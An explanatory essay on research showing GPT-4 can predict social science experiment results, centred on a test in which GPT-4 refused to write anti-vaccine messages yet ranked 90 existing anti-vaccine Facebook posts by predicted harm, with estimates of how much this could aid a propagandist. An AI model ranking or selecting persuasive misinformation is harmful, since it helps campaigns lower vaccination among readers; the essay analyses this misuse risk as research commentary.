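# Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues on the misuse of language models that predict experiments

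## How the authors used GPT-4 to predict experiments

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* is a working paper that Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer released in August 2024. Its main finding is that GPT-4 could forecast the results of many social science experiments fairly accurately. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The researchers also tested whether this ability could help someone do harm, by having GPT-4 pick out the anti-vaccine posts that most lower people's willingness to be vaccinated, and they proposed safeguards against such use. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in July 2026.

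Hewitt and Ashokkumar contributed equally to the working paper. Hewitt is a senior research fellow at Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society (PACS) and directs a research collective that helps public communication campaigns test how persuasive their messages are. Ashokkumar was a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford and is now an assistant professor of psychology at Harvard. Ghezae and Willer were Hewitt's colleagues at Stanford.

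Predicting experiments is a dual-use ability, meaning that it can serve good or bad ends. A health department could use it to predict which of ten draft leaflets will persuade the most people to get vaccinated, and a propagandist could use it to predict which of ten draft posts will put the most people off. Traditionally, either would have to recruit a few thousand people and run a test, which costs money and takes time. A language model can give either of them a forecast for very little money.

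### What a survey experiment measures

In an invented example, a researcher recruits 1,000 adults and splits them at random into two groups of 500. The first group reads a short text about a town where a new bus lane cut ten minutes off the average commute. The second, the control group, reads a text of the same length about the history of umbrellas. Everyone then rates, from 0 to 100, how much they would support a bus lane on their own main street. The first group averages 58 and the control group 52.

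The difference, 6 percentage points, is the treatment effect of the bus lane text. Because people were assigned to the two groups at random, the groups should be alike in everything else (age, politics, car ownership), and the text is the only systematic reason for their answers to differ. Social scientists use experiments like this, called survey experiments, to study how a framing, an argument or a piece of information changes people's opinions.

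The 6-point effect is an estimate. A different 1,000 people would have given a slightly different number, perhaps 4 or 7. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error on this effect is about 3 points either way. This sampling error limits how well any forecast can match the measured result.

### From prompts to a predicted effect

Ashokkumar and colleagues simulate an experiment by prompting GPT-4 to predict individual participants' answers. Each prompt begins with a demographic profile of a hypothetical American, and the profiles together make up a representative sample of the country. In the bus lane case, one profile might describe a 46-year-old woman in Texas with a high school diploma and moderate politics. The prompt then gives the stimulus, which is the text that real participants in one of the conditions had read. It ends with the outcome question,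 its answer scale, and an instruction to estimate how this person would answer after reading the text. GPT-4 returns a number, such as 61, which is treated as one simulated participant's answer.

A single answer of this kind is not very informative, because a language model's output can shift with trivial changes in a prompt's wording or layout, and one profile represents only one sort of person. The authors therefore ran many prompts for each condition, varying the format and the profile, and averaged the results, which tends to cancel out the quirks of any one phrasing.

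The last step is a subtraction. The authors did the same for the control condition and took the difference between the two averages:

$$\text{predicted effect} = \text{mean simulated answer (treatment)} - \text{mean simulated answer (control)}$$

Suppose the simulated participants average 71 after the bus lane text and 60 after the umbrella text. The predicted effect is 11 points.

Both simulated averages are well above the real ones, 58 and 52, but subtracting one simulated average from the other removes much of the error. If GPT-4 overestimates everyone's support for bus lanes by 8 points, the 8 points are in both averages and cancel. A model can therefore predict effects well even when it estimates the averages badly. It is also possible for a model to reproduce polls perfectly without its answers changing sensibly in response to a new argument. The working paper therefore went beyond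 earlier research. Lisa Argyle and colleagues had shown in *Out of One, Many* (2023) that GPT-3, given the backgrounds of real survey respondents, could reproduce many patterns in how such people answer surveys. There was much less evidence on whether a model could also predict the effect of changing what people read.

### How close the predictions came

The authors built an archive of 70 survey experiments from the United States, with 105,165 participants. Most experiments test several texts or ask several questions, so the archive yielded 476 treatment effects, about seven per experiment. All 70 had nationally representative samples, and their designers had preregistered them by filing their plans before collecting the data. Preregistration guards against researchers choosing an analysis after seeing the data because it gives a striking result. A model tested against such results would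 be scored partly on how well it predicts those choices.

The measure of success is the correlation, r, between the predicted effects and the measured ones. Write $x_i$ for the predicted size of effect $i$ and $y_i$ for the measured size, with bars for the averages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation coefficient r is 1 if all the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relation and -1 if they all lie on a falling line. Hewitt and colleagues found r = 0.85 for GPT-4. The square of r is about 0.72, so a straight line fitted to the predictions accounts for about 72% of the variation in the measured effects.

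Even a perfect forecaster would not have scored 1. The measured effects contain sampling error, and nobody can forecast which 1,000 people happen to turn up. The adjusted correlation, r_adj, corrects for this: it estimates how closely the predictions would track the effects if every experiment had been large enough to have no sampling error at all. The textbook correction goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904:

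$$r_{adj} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}}}$$

Reliability here is the share of the variation in the measured effects that is real rather than noise. The working paper's adjusted correlation is 0.91. By Spearman's formula, the increase from 0.85 to 0.91 implies a reliability of about 0.87, so roughly an eighth of the variation in the archive would be noise. The correction is modest, which suggests that most of these experiments were big enough to test the predictions fairly.

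GPT-4 does not seem to have predicted the results mainly by recalling them from its training data, which presumably included a lot of social science. The authors compared studies published before that data ended with studies that were still unpublished then. The correlation was 0.74 for the published studies and 0.90 for the unpublished ones. Recall should have made it higher for the published studies.

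The split is good evidence that GPT-4 was not just remembering results, but I would not read much into its higher correlation on studies it had never seen. It would be strange for a model to predict unseen studies better. Correlations depend on how widely the true effects vary, so the gap may only reflect a wider spread of effects in those studies.

Effects that range from -10 to 20 points are easier to rank than effects that range from 0 to 3, so if the unpublished experiments happened to include more large effects, their correlation would be higher for that reason alone. The split also doesn't show that GPT-4 can handle subjects unlike any in its training data. A new experiment on partisan framing resembles dozens of older ones, and GPT-4's training data probably included many of them.

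Pooling 476 effects from 70 experiments also affects the headline correlation. It is higher if GPT-4 can tell which experiments produce big effects, and also if it can tell which text works best within one experiment. Someone choosing between ten leaflets on one subject needs only the second skill, which is harder. The correlations were lower in megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions aimed at the same outcome.

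The authors also collected forecasts of the same kind from 2,659 lay people to compare with GPT-4's. Together, these reached r = 0.79, against 0.85 for GPT-4. The difference is small, and the human figure is perhaps more surprising, because it shows that ordinary people, taken together, are good at guessing what will sway others. A typical person guessing alone would do worse, since averaging many guesses cancels individual mistakes. In his commentary on the *Nature* paper, Steve Bickley, of the economics school at Queensland University of Technology, pointed out that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts gave better accuracy than either alone. That can happen only if the two make partly different mistakes, so GPT-4 was not just reproducing the crowd's guess.

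### Right order, wrong size

These correlations don't measure whether the predicted effects were the right size. Suppose three messages have true effects of 2, 4 and 6 points and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12. The correlation is 1, even though every prediction is double the true effect. Multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number doesn't change r, because the multiplier appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula and cancels.

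GPT-4's predictions exaggerated the effects. In the working paper, predicted effects fit the measured effects best when multiplied by a scaling factor of 0.56. That factor would reduce the invented bus lane forecast from 11 points to about 6. Bickley said the predicted effects in the *Nature* version were around twice the real ones.

Some of that shrinkage would be needed even if GPT-4 hadn't exaggerated the effects, because the best-fitting line pulls imperfect predictions toward the average. Predictions with the same spread as the measured effects and a correlation of 0.85 with them would still be multiplied by 0.85. If 0.56 is an ordinary regression slope, GPT-4's predicted effects were spread about one and a half times as widely as the measured ones (0.85 divided by 0.56).

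It is less clear why the predicted effects are too large. One plausible reason is that a prompt puts the stimulus directly before the question, with no distractions. Real participants skim, and many already hold opinions that a paragraph will not change.

A researcher who plans a study around a predicted effect twice the true size will recruit only a quarter of the participants needed, because the required number is proportional to the inverse square of the effect size. Rescaling the predictions helps, but the factor of 0.56 came from comparing predictions with real results across this archive, and other subjects or kinds of message may need a different factor. The exaggeration hardly matters to someone who only wants to choose the strongest of several messages, since rescaling leaves their order unchanged.

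### From the working paper to *Nature*

The *Nature* paper, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), lists Ashokkumar first and Hewitt second. The main archive still holds 70 experiments, now with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The authors again found that GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects, including for studies that nobody had published or posted publicly before the training data ended. They also asked 460 social scientists how they would probably use such predictions and what risks they saw.

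The authors became more cautious when comparing GPT-4 with people. In 2024 they described it as "equaling or surpassing" human forecasters, but in 2026 they called its accuracy similar to that of pooled human forecasts. The later wording seems fairer, given the gap between 0.85 and 0.79.

The revised paper also reports high correlations for prominent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Bickley complains that companies can change or retire proprietary models like GPT-4 without notice, leaving other scientists unable to repeat the work. Open-weight models address this complaint because a downloaded copy doesn't change. But whoever downloaded it can also keep using it for any purpose, which undermines any hope that a few companies could control access to the method.

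The authors had already released a public demo, linked from the working paper's page, that predicts treatment effects on American adults. It runs on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, to keep hosting costs down, so the accuracy figures for GPT-4 may not apply to it.

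## The test with anti-vaccine Facebook posts

To test whether GPT-4 could identify harmful messages, Ashokkumar and colleagues needed messages whose effects on real people researchers had already measured. They took them from *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, published in *Science* in May 2024. Allen was a doctoral student at MIT, where Rand was a professor, and Watts was a professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Many people blamed social media misinformation for the low uptake of the COVID-19 vaccine in the United States, and the three researchers wanted to estimate how much it had contributed.

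### How the posts affected real readers

In Allen and colleagues' framework, a post's impact combines exposure (how many people see it) with persuasive influence (how much it changes the intentions of those who do). A post that lacks either one does no harm. The researchers could get exposure from Facebook's viewing data, but to measure influence they ran two survey experiments with 18,725 participants in total.

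In the first experiment, a single piece of vaccine misinformation lowered people's stated intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points on average, according to VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation*. The second experiment compared 90 vaccine-related articles and had 10,122 participants. Hewitt and colleagues later tested GPT-4's predictions against these 90 measured effects. Their working paper gives the number of participants as 9,228, perhaps because they left out some of the responses.

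The best predictor of an article's harm was how strongly it implied that vaccines endanger health. Accurate articles can imply this too. The *Chicago Tribune*, for instance, ran a story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The death was real and the authorities were investigating it, but a reader could easily conclude that the vaccine had killed the doctor. When a country vaccinates millions of people, some will die within two weeks of a dose for unrelated reasons.

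The team then used crowdsourced judgments and machine learning to extend the experimental results to 13,206 links about vaccines. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false or misleading did more damage per view than unflagged ones, but they received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views, or about 8 million (MIT Sloan, 2024). The *Tribune* story alone reached more than 50 million Facebook users.

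Exposure therefore determined the result. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center, unflagged vaccine-skeptical content lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.28 points per Facebook user, about 46 times the 0.05 points for flagged content. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* put the number of people affected very roughly at 3 million.

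The 2.28 points are a modeled total for all the content of this kind that an average user came across, so they depend on extrapolating to thousands of links that no participant read. The second experiment measured its 90 effects directly, with random assignment, which makes a fair test of GPT-4 possible. These effects cover only persuasive influence, so the test did not require GPT-4 to predict which posts would spread.

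### GPT-4 refused to write but agreed to predict

Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write an anti-vaccine message. It refused, as AI companies train their models to do with such requests.

The same model nevertheless predicted how people would respond to existing anti-vaccine messages. Hewitt and colleagues used the same method as in the main archive to predict the effect of each of the 90 posts. They then ranked the posts from most to least harmful by predicted effect.

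A model might refuse the first task because it asks for anti-vaccine propaganda, and the harm is visible in the text the model would write. It might accept the second because the reply is only a number on a survey scale. A health department deciding which rumors to rebut first would want the same numbers. Any harm depends on how someone later uses the ranking, and the model's reply doesn't show that.

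The refusal also matters less because persuasive anti-vaccine material is already plentiful. Allen and colleagues had thousands of links, many of them from mainstream newspapers. Someone who has many posts but doesn't know which ones work doesn't need a model to write more.

### A weak correlation with a high ceiling on noise

The predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at r = 0.49, far below the 0.85 that GPT-4 reached on the main archive. But the adjusted correlation, which corrects for sampling error, was 0.96, slightly above the main archive's 0.91. The raw and adjusted correlations can differ this much because the measured effects of these posts were very noisy.

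If the authors' correction works like Spearman's, the two correlations reveal how noisy:

$$\text{reliability} = \left(\frac{r}{r_{adj}}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.49}{0.96}\right)^2 \approx 0.26$$

Only about a quarter of the variation between the 90 measured effects would then reflect real differences between the posts, and the rest would come from chance in who read which post. By the same calculation, chance accounted for about an eighth of the variation in the main archive.

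There are two reasons to expect so much noise. If each of the 9,228 participants read one of the 90 posts, each post had only about 100 readers, which is a small group for measuring a shift of a few points. The posts are also similar, since all of them concern vaccines and all the effects are on the same outcome, so the real differences between them are probably small and easily lost in sampling error.

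A forecaster that knew the true effect of every post would have scored only about 0.51 on this dataset, the square root of 0.26. GPT-4 came close to that with 0.49, even though telling apart messages on one subject is the harder skill.

GPT-4 clearly ranked the posts much better than chance, but the adjusted correlation of 0.96 is too uncertain to show whether its predictions were good or nearly perfect. With 90 posts, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.49 runs from about 0.32 to 0.63. Dividing both ends by 0.51 gives an adjusted correlation between about 0.6 and the maximum of 1. This range also treats the reliability as known, although it was estimated from noisy data. If the true reliability were 0.40, the same r of 0.49 would give an adjusted correlation of 0.77.

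The same ceiling makes the models harder to compare. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that accuracy rose with each generation of GPT models, and that Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, did about as well as GPT-4. Claude comes from another company, with its own training data and safety training, so the ability is not peculiar to OpenAI's models. But a model better than both could hardly have scored higher. The tie at 0.49 could mean that the two models are equally good, or that they differ somewhat in quality but both came close to the limit of the data.

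GPT-4 may have used a fairly simple judgment to rank the articles. The most harmful articles were those that most strongly implied a health risk, so a model that detected this implication and predicted that people would react to it would get much of the ranking right. That would still count as prediction, but would be less impressive than a detailed grasp of how Americans think about vaccines.

### How harmful the chosen posts were

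Someone who wants to do harm cares more about the top of the ranking than about the ranking as a whole. The five posts that GPT-4 predicted would be most harmful had lowered vaccination intentions by 2.77 points on average. The post it ranked first had lowered them by 4.1 points, with a p-value of 0.019. If that post had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear in about 2 out of 100 experiments.

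The p-value also shows how precise the 4.1 is. A two-sided p-value of 0.019 corresponds to an estimate about 2.35 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 4.1 divided by 2.35, or roughly 1.75 points. The 95% interval is then

$$4.1 \pm 1.96 \times 1.75 \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 7.5 \text{ points.}$$

At the low end of that range the post barely matters, and at the high end it is a remarkably effective piece of propaganda.

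The average over the five posts, 2.77 points, is more reliable than the estimate for the top post alone. If the other four were measured about as precisely as the top post, the margin of error on the average is around 1.5 points, or a little more because all five share a control group. The other four must have averaged about 2.4 points. The top post probably isn't much more harmful than the others, and its true effect is more likely to be near 3 points than above 4.

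These numbers would be much weaker evidence if Ashokkumar and colleagues had picked the posts by looking at the measured effects. Suppose 90 posts have no effect, and each is measured with a standard error of 1.75 points. By chance, some will seem to lower intentions and others to raise them. The largest of 90 random draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.5 standard errors from the center, so the post that looked most harmful would seem to lower intentions by a little over 4 points. If someone picked that post from the results and reported an effect of 4.1 points, the effect would be due entirely to chance.

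Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The most extreme result in an experiment is usually due partly to luck, which won't carry over to a second experiment, so the winner usually does worse there.

GPT-4's choice avoids the problem because the model ranked the posts from their text alone. Sampling error in the top post's result was therefore as likely to make it look harmless as harmful. The 4.1 and the 2.77 are imprecise, but the selection didn't inflate them. They are also more persuasive evidence of misuse potential than the adjusted correlation because they involve no correction for noise.

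GPT-4's five picks did nearly twice as much harm as an average piece of misinformation in the first experiment, which caused a drop of 1.5 points. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different sets of articles. A better one would compare the five picks with five posts drawn at random from the same 90, or with five that a person had chosen after a quick read.

All these figures measure what people said they intended to do. ScienceAlert pointed out that intentions are not the same as vaccinations, and that Allen and colleagues studied only one country. A drop of 2.77 points in average intention does not mean that 28 out of every 1,000 readers skipped the vaccine. Some readers may have forgotten the post by the next day, and others may have had an employer who required the shot. The participants also read what the researchers showed them, whereas people on Facebook scroll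 past most of what they see. Nobody spread the five posts among real users and counted vaccinations, and doing so would have been unethical.

### Whether GPT-4 already knew the answers

The argument about the winner's curse depends on the measured effects being absent from GPT-4's training data. If the data had included them, the ranking would not have been independent of them. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, name memorization as a threat to studies that check simulated participants against human results.

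It seems unlikely that the models recalled the study's results directly from their training data. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, more than a year before *Science* published the study, and Claude 3 Opus also came out before publication. An early draft in the training data or a later update of the model could weaken this argument, but GPT-4 would still have needed the separate results for 90 posts, not just the paper's main findings.

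A subtler kind of help from GPT-4's training data is harder to rule out. The articles date from the first vaccine rollout in 2021, and the most popular had enormous audiences, so the data may well have included some of them, along with comments from people they had frightened and columns by journalists worried about their effect. GPT-4 could then have roughly estimated which stories put people off vaccination without inferring it from the text. A propagandist testing new posts would not have this help.

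This also makes the improvement across GPT generations harder to interpret. Newer models are more capable, but their training data also runs to a later date, and the earliest GPT-3 models were trained before a COVID-19 vaccine existed. The improvement could come from better reasoning about readers or from training on more text about the vaccine. A test on posts about a new health scare, written after a model's training data ended, would separate the two explanations.

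More general evidence also suggests that language models can forecast results they have not seen. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, described new work by the economist Eva Vivalt in which language models predicted the outcomes of randomized trials with surprising accuracy. The trials were published in 2026 and had been preregistered with the American Economic Association. Ben Recht, who teaches a seminar on forecasting, finds the idea of replacing survey participants with language models baffling, but he considers the models excellent at prediction. Vivalt's work makes the result with the 90 posts more believable but doesn't confirm it, because economic trials differ greatly from Facebook posts about vaccines.

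### The test in the *Nature* version

Ashokkumar and colleagues kept the misuse test in their 2026 *Nature* paper, where they list misuse and bias among the risks they assessed. Bickley describes the test much as the working paper does, saying that GPT-4 may refuse to generate anti-vaccine messages but can still help to identify which messages in an existing set would be most effective. The researchers tested whether GPT-4 could choose among existing posts, which does not show that it could improve a post or come up with a new argument against vaccines.

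The revised paper adds some evidence on the underlying skill of comparing many messages with the same aim. It includes 15 megastudies with 606 effects, up from nine with 346. The correlations were again lower than in the main archive, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. Megastudies usually test interventions meant to help people, such as reminders to get a flu shot, so they can't replace a test on a second set of harmful posts.

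Bickley also reports that GPT-4 generally predicted responses well across demographic groups, but somewhat better for white and Republican samples. Allen and colleagues' participants were all in the United States, and models have an unusual amount of American text to learn from. Models could be considerably worse at ranking anti-vaccine posts for a country where less public debate happens online, or in a language with less written material, but neither version of the paper tests this.

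## How much such predictions could help a propagandist

The five posts GPT-4 picked lowered vaccination intentions by 2.77 points on average, but five posts drawn at random from the same 90 might have lowered them somewhat too. If a propagandist already has the posts, the model helps only to the extent that its picks lower intentions more than the posts the propagandist would have chosen without it.

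The same difference is a benefit when the messages are good ones. Ashokkumar and colleagues surveyed social scientists for the *Nature* paper and also used their archives to assess several uses and risks themselves. The uses included choosing between interventions and the risks included misuse, both of which involve the same ranking.

### What a correlation is worth

Animal breeders, who also have to choose by an imperfect indicator of quality, have a formula for the expected gain from choosing:

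$$\text{expected gain} = \rho \times i \times \sigma$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the predictions and the true effects, and σ is the spread (standard deviation) of the true effects, in percentage points. The selection intensity, i, is how many standard deviations the chosen messages' average prediction lies above the average for all messages. If a straight line describes the relation between predictions and true effects, a message whose prediction is one standard deviation above average has an expected true effect ρσ above average. The chosen messages therefore have an expected advantage of iρσ.

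The adjusted correlation is the right value for ρ because sampling error in an experiment doesn't change how a post affects its readers.

If the predictions follow a bell curve, the top 5 of 90 average about 2 standard deviations above the mean prediction. The table gives an illustrative example in which the true effects have a spread of 1.5 points.

| Correlation with true effects | Where GPT-4 reached it | Expected gain from picking 5 of 90 |
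|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | Anti-vaccine posts | 2.9 points |
| 0.61 | Megastudies run as surveys | 1.8 points |
| 0.33 | Megastudies run in the field | 1.0 point |

These are gains over a random choice from the same 90. The measured 2.77 is a comparison with people in the control group, so its similarity to the 2.9 in the first row is a coincidence.

The spread of 1.5 points is an assumption, and the true spread may have been smaller. If the standard error of about 1.75 points for GPT-4's top post was typical, and a quarter of the variation in the measured effects was real, the true effects of the 90 posts had a spread of about 1 point, and all three gains would shrink by a third.

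The two lower correlations come from the megastudies in the 2024 working paper by Hewitt and colleagues. They are probably a better guide than the 0.96, which comes from one small, noisy set of posts. They are also a better guide than the correlation for the main archive, because a propagandist chooses between messages with the same aim.

It is harder to say which of the two figures better fits a propagandist's situation. People who see a post while scrolling are more like participants in a field experiment than like people paid to read a text, which favors the 0.33. But field megastudies often include interventions that aren't messages, such as small rewards for going to the gym, and GPT-4 may predict their effects less accurately than those of text.

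### Compared with an experiment or a panel of experts

Even a correlation of 0.33 compares fairly well with a real experiment. Allen and colleagues' second experiment was so noisy that its measured effects would correlate with the true ones at only about 0.51. Someone who used those results to choose five posts could expect to gain about 1.5 points in the example, less than someone who used a forecaster with a correlation of 0.61.

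An experiment on these 90 posts would need roughly 15,000 participants to be as good a guide as a forecast with a correlation of 0.61, and roughly 3,000 to match one with a correlation of 0.33, since noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of participants. These figures assume that the megastudy correlations carry over to anti-vaccine posts, which nobody has shown. But if they carry over even approximately, a few hours of prompting would replace a study that costs thousands of dollars and requires a survey company's cooperation.

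A propagandist could instead rely on experts' forecasts. In the 2024 megastudies for which experts had also made forecasts, GPT-4's predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.37 and the experts' at 0.25. Sampling error lowers both figures in the same proportion, so by the formula, a propagandist would gain about one and a half times as much by choosing with GPT-4 as by choosing with the experts. In the *Nature* version, however, GPT-4 did only about as well as the pooled experts.

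A government agency with a propaganda department might therefore gain little accuracy from a model and mainly save time. A lone activist or a small firm would gain more, because they have no panel of experts to consult.

### Later tests of the ability to rank

Other researchers have found that GPT-4 can forecast which effects will be large. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) tested it on a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts correlated with the measured effect sizes at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the previous model. This was a single experiment, but the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 fits the improvement across model generations that Ashokkumar and colleagues saw with the anti-vaccine posts.

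Language models have also had some success in predicting field experiments. *The AI interviewer*, a paper about models that conduct interviews, cites work by Chen and colleagues in which language models predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics with about 78% accuracy. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.33, because predicting an experiment's outcome is a different task from ranking 90 similar messages.

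A climate study had less favorable results. Li and Ji (2026), in *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had received one of 11 interventions or none. They gave three models each person's profile, including age, education, household possessions and politics, along with the text of any intervention the person had received. The models predicted the person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to do a task that paid for planting trees.

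The models described beliefs well, with an average error across countries of less than 1 point on a 100-point scale. But their predicted treatment effects, averaged over the three outcomes, were off by about 9 points. The two kinds of error were only weakly related across countries, with correlations between -0.08 and 0.22.

Simple regression models predicted treatment effects with about half the error, roughly 4 points. The comparison is a little unfair, because Li and Ji trained the regressions on real responses to every intervention, and someone forecasting the effect of a new message has no such data.

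An error of 9 points would leave the ranking of messages intact if the exaggeration were uniform, but it was uneven, which threatens the ranking. The GPT model overestimated effects on belief by about 10 points for interventions that work through imagination, such as writing a letter to a future generation, but by only about 3 points for those that appeal to culture and group norms. Anyone comparing the two types would see a false difference of nearly 7 points, which is larger than the effect of most messages.

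This matters less for the anti-vaccine posts, which were mostly of one type, than it would for a propagandist choosing between a frightening news story, a joke and an appeal to religious identity.

Li and Ji also edited some of the texts to remove their persuasive force while keeping their structure. The GPT model's overestimates for belief and policy support then shrank. For a message about scientific consensus, the overestimate for belief fell by 4.5 points. So the model was responding to what makes a text persuasive, which it must do to rank texts by persuasiveness.

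Models seem to overestimate how closely people's actions follow their opinions. Among the real participants, belief in climate change and willingness to do the tree task were nearly unrelated (a correlation of 0.11). In the GPT model's simulations the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the researchers had the model reason step by step from a person's values and beliefs to their actions. That prompt reduced the error in predicted effects on belief from 12.5 to 3.9 points but left the error for action almost unchanged (8.4 before and 8.7 after). A post that a model ranks first for discouraging vaccination could therefore change opinions without reducing vaccinations.

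All three models in the study (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) were small and cheap, and by late 2026 they were far behind the best available. Stronger models may make smaller errors.

### Training a model for the job

GPT-4 was a general-purpose model. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained smaller open-weight models specifically to predict experiments. They collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, trained the models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

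They measured how closely the predicted spread of answers in each condition matched the real one. The best model, with 14 billion parameters, came 26% closer than before the training and 13% closer than GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than GPT-4. The gain was much larger when a model had been trained on part of the same study. After training on three quarters of the conditions, a different model, with 8 billion parameters, came 71% closer on the rest.

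The second result is more useful to a propagandist because it suggests that someone could test a few dozen messages on real people and train a small model to predict responses to the rest. But the evidence is indirect, because Kolluri and colleagues scored predictions of the distribution of answers, not of treatment effects. A model can get much closer to the distribution by learning that most people choose the middle of a scale, and still be unable to predict which of two messages changes their answers more.

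### Replacing participants is harder than ranking messages

Much of the criticism of simulated participants concerns a more ambitious use, in which researchers collect answers from a model instead of from people. Hullman and colleagues argue that however closely simulated answers matched human ones in past studies, they could still be systematically biased in the next. They report that in one large replication effort, simulated participants produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, depending on the model. Scientists who published such results would risk reporting effects that don't exist.

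They recommend statistical calibration for research that has to support firm conclusions. This method combines answers from a sample of real people with a larger number of simulated answers, and uses the real answers to correct the model's bias. They are more relaxed about exploratory work, in which a researcher simulates many designs, picks the most promising and tests it on people.

Choosing propaganda is much closer to exploratory work. A propagandist doesn't need an unbiased estimate or a valid p-value, and a wrong pick wastes one post. They could also use a model to cut 90 posts to ten and test only those ten on real people. With 9,000 participants, each post would then have about 900 readers instead of 100, and the standard errors would be a third as large. The objections that should stop a scientist from replacing participants with models are therefore little reason to worry less about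 misuse.

### Targeting particular groups

A propagandist might also want to know which message works best on young men, or on Republicans. This requires a model to predict how the effect of a message differs between groups. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions of such differences by gender, ethnicity and party were only weakly to moderately accurate.

A model can predict effects accurately within each group and still be poor at predicting how they differ between groups. Suppose a post lowers intentions by 3 points among both men and women. A model that predicts this is right about each group, but its predictions don't help a propagandist choose which one to target. Most differences between groups are probably small, and they are hard to measure. If researchers split a sample into two equal halves, the difference in effect between the halves has twice the standard error of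 the overall effect. Some of the apparent weakness in GPT-4's predictions may come from that noise.

The selection formula shows why targeting adds little in these conditions. If a group's responses departed from the overall effects by 0.5 points on average, and the model predicted these departures with a correlation of 0.3 (both numbers are invented), even picking the 5 of 90 messages with the largest predicted departures would add only 0.3 points for that group.

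Two of the later studies support this. *The AI interviewer* cites Cui and colleagues' replication of 154 psychology experiments, in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are cases where one factor changes the effect of another. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

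Ratto studied opinions, not changes in opinion, so a model's errors about a group might partly cancel when someone subtracts its prediction for one condition from its prediction for another. But the direction of the errors isn't predictable either. Ratto found that models exaggerate the differences between groups on some topics and understate them on others. A Pew Research Center report by Smith (2026), *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that models mainly exaggerate these differences and tend to present some opinions as nearly universal. A propagandist who relied on such a model could end up writing for an exaggerated picture of the audience.

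More data about each person improved predictions only slightly in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used people's answers to more than 500 questions to build digital twins, which are simulations of specific individuals, and then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on both the people and their twins. The average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was 0.20, compared with 0.15 when the model knew only 14 demographic facts, such as age, education and party. The extra questions did not bring the twins' answers significantly closer to the people's own than demographics alone did.

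The correlation of 0.20 measures how well a model can tell one person from another, while the 0.85 in the main archive measures how well it can tell one treatment's average effect from another's. The two aren't comparable, because averaging over many people removes most of what makes individuals hard to predict. The twins' poor performance is therefore evidence against using models to replace participants or to tailor propaganda to individuals, but it is little evidence about whether models can rank messages for the public as a whole.

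The twins may also improve. A revised version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) responds to Peng and colleagues and applies their benchmarks to simulations built from richer accounts that people gave of themselves. These simulations' answers were closer to the participants' answers than to the underlying model's defaults, which was not true of the earlier twins. Few propagandists have such rich accounts from the people they want to reach.

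### Writing the messages as well

Language models can also write the messages a propagandist would choose from. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), by Hui Bai and colleagues, including Willer, reports three preregistered experiments with 4,829 participants. Messages written by language models changed participants' views on policies such as a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban about as much as messages written by ordinary people.

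Combining the two abilities would give a propagandist more messages to choose from, but the returns diminish quickly. The selection intensity is about 1.5 for the best of 10 messages, 2.5 for the best of 90, and only 3.2 for the best of 1,000. A thousand variations on one argument would also have similar effects, so choosing the best of them would gain less.

### Evidence from real campaigns

No publicly documented influence campaign seems to have tested its messages on simulated readers before posting them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports on the operations they detect, and the operators in these reports have mostly used models to produce material such as posts, comments and articles.

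This is only weak evidence that nobody does it. A request to write 50 angry comments in the voices of 50 invented Americans looks suspicious, but a request to predict survey answers looks like market research. The companies also can't see how people use models on their own computers.

But propagandists may feel little need for simulated readers. They can post all 90 messages at almost no cost and see which ones spread among real people. This measures reach but not persuasion, which a model could help them estimate. In Allen and colleagues' study of Facebook, however, the harm a post did depended mostly on its reach.

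## The proposed safeguards and the obstacles to them

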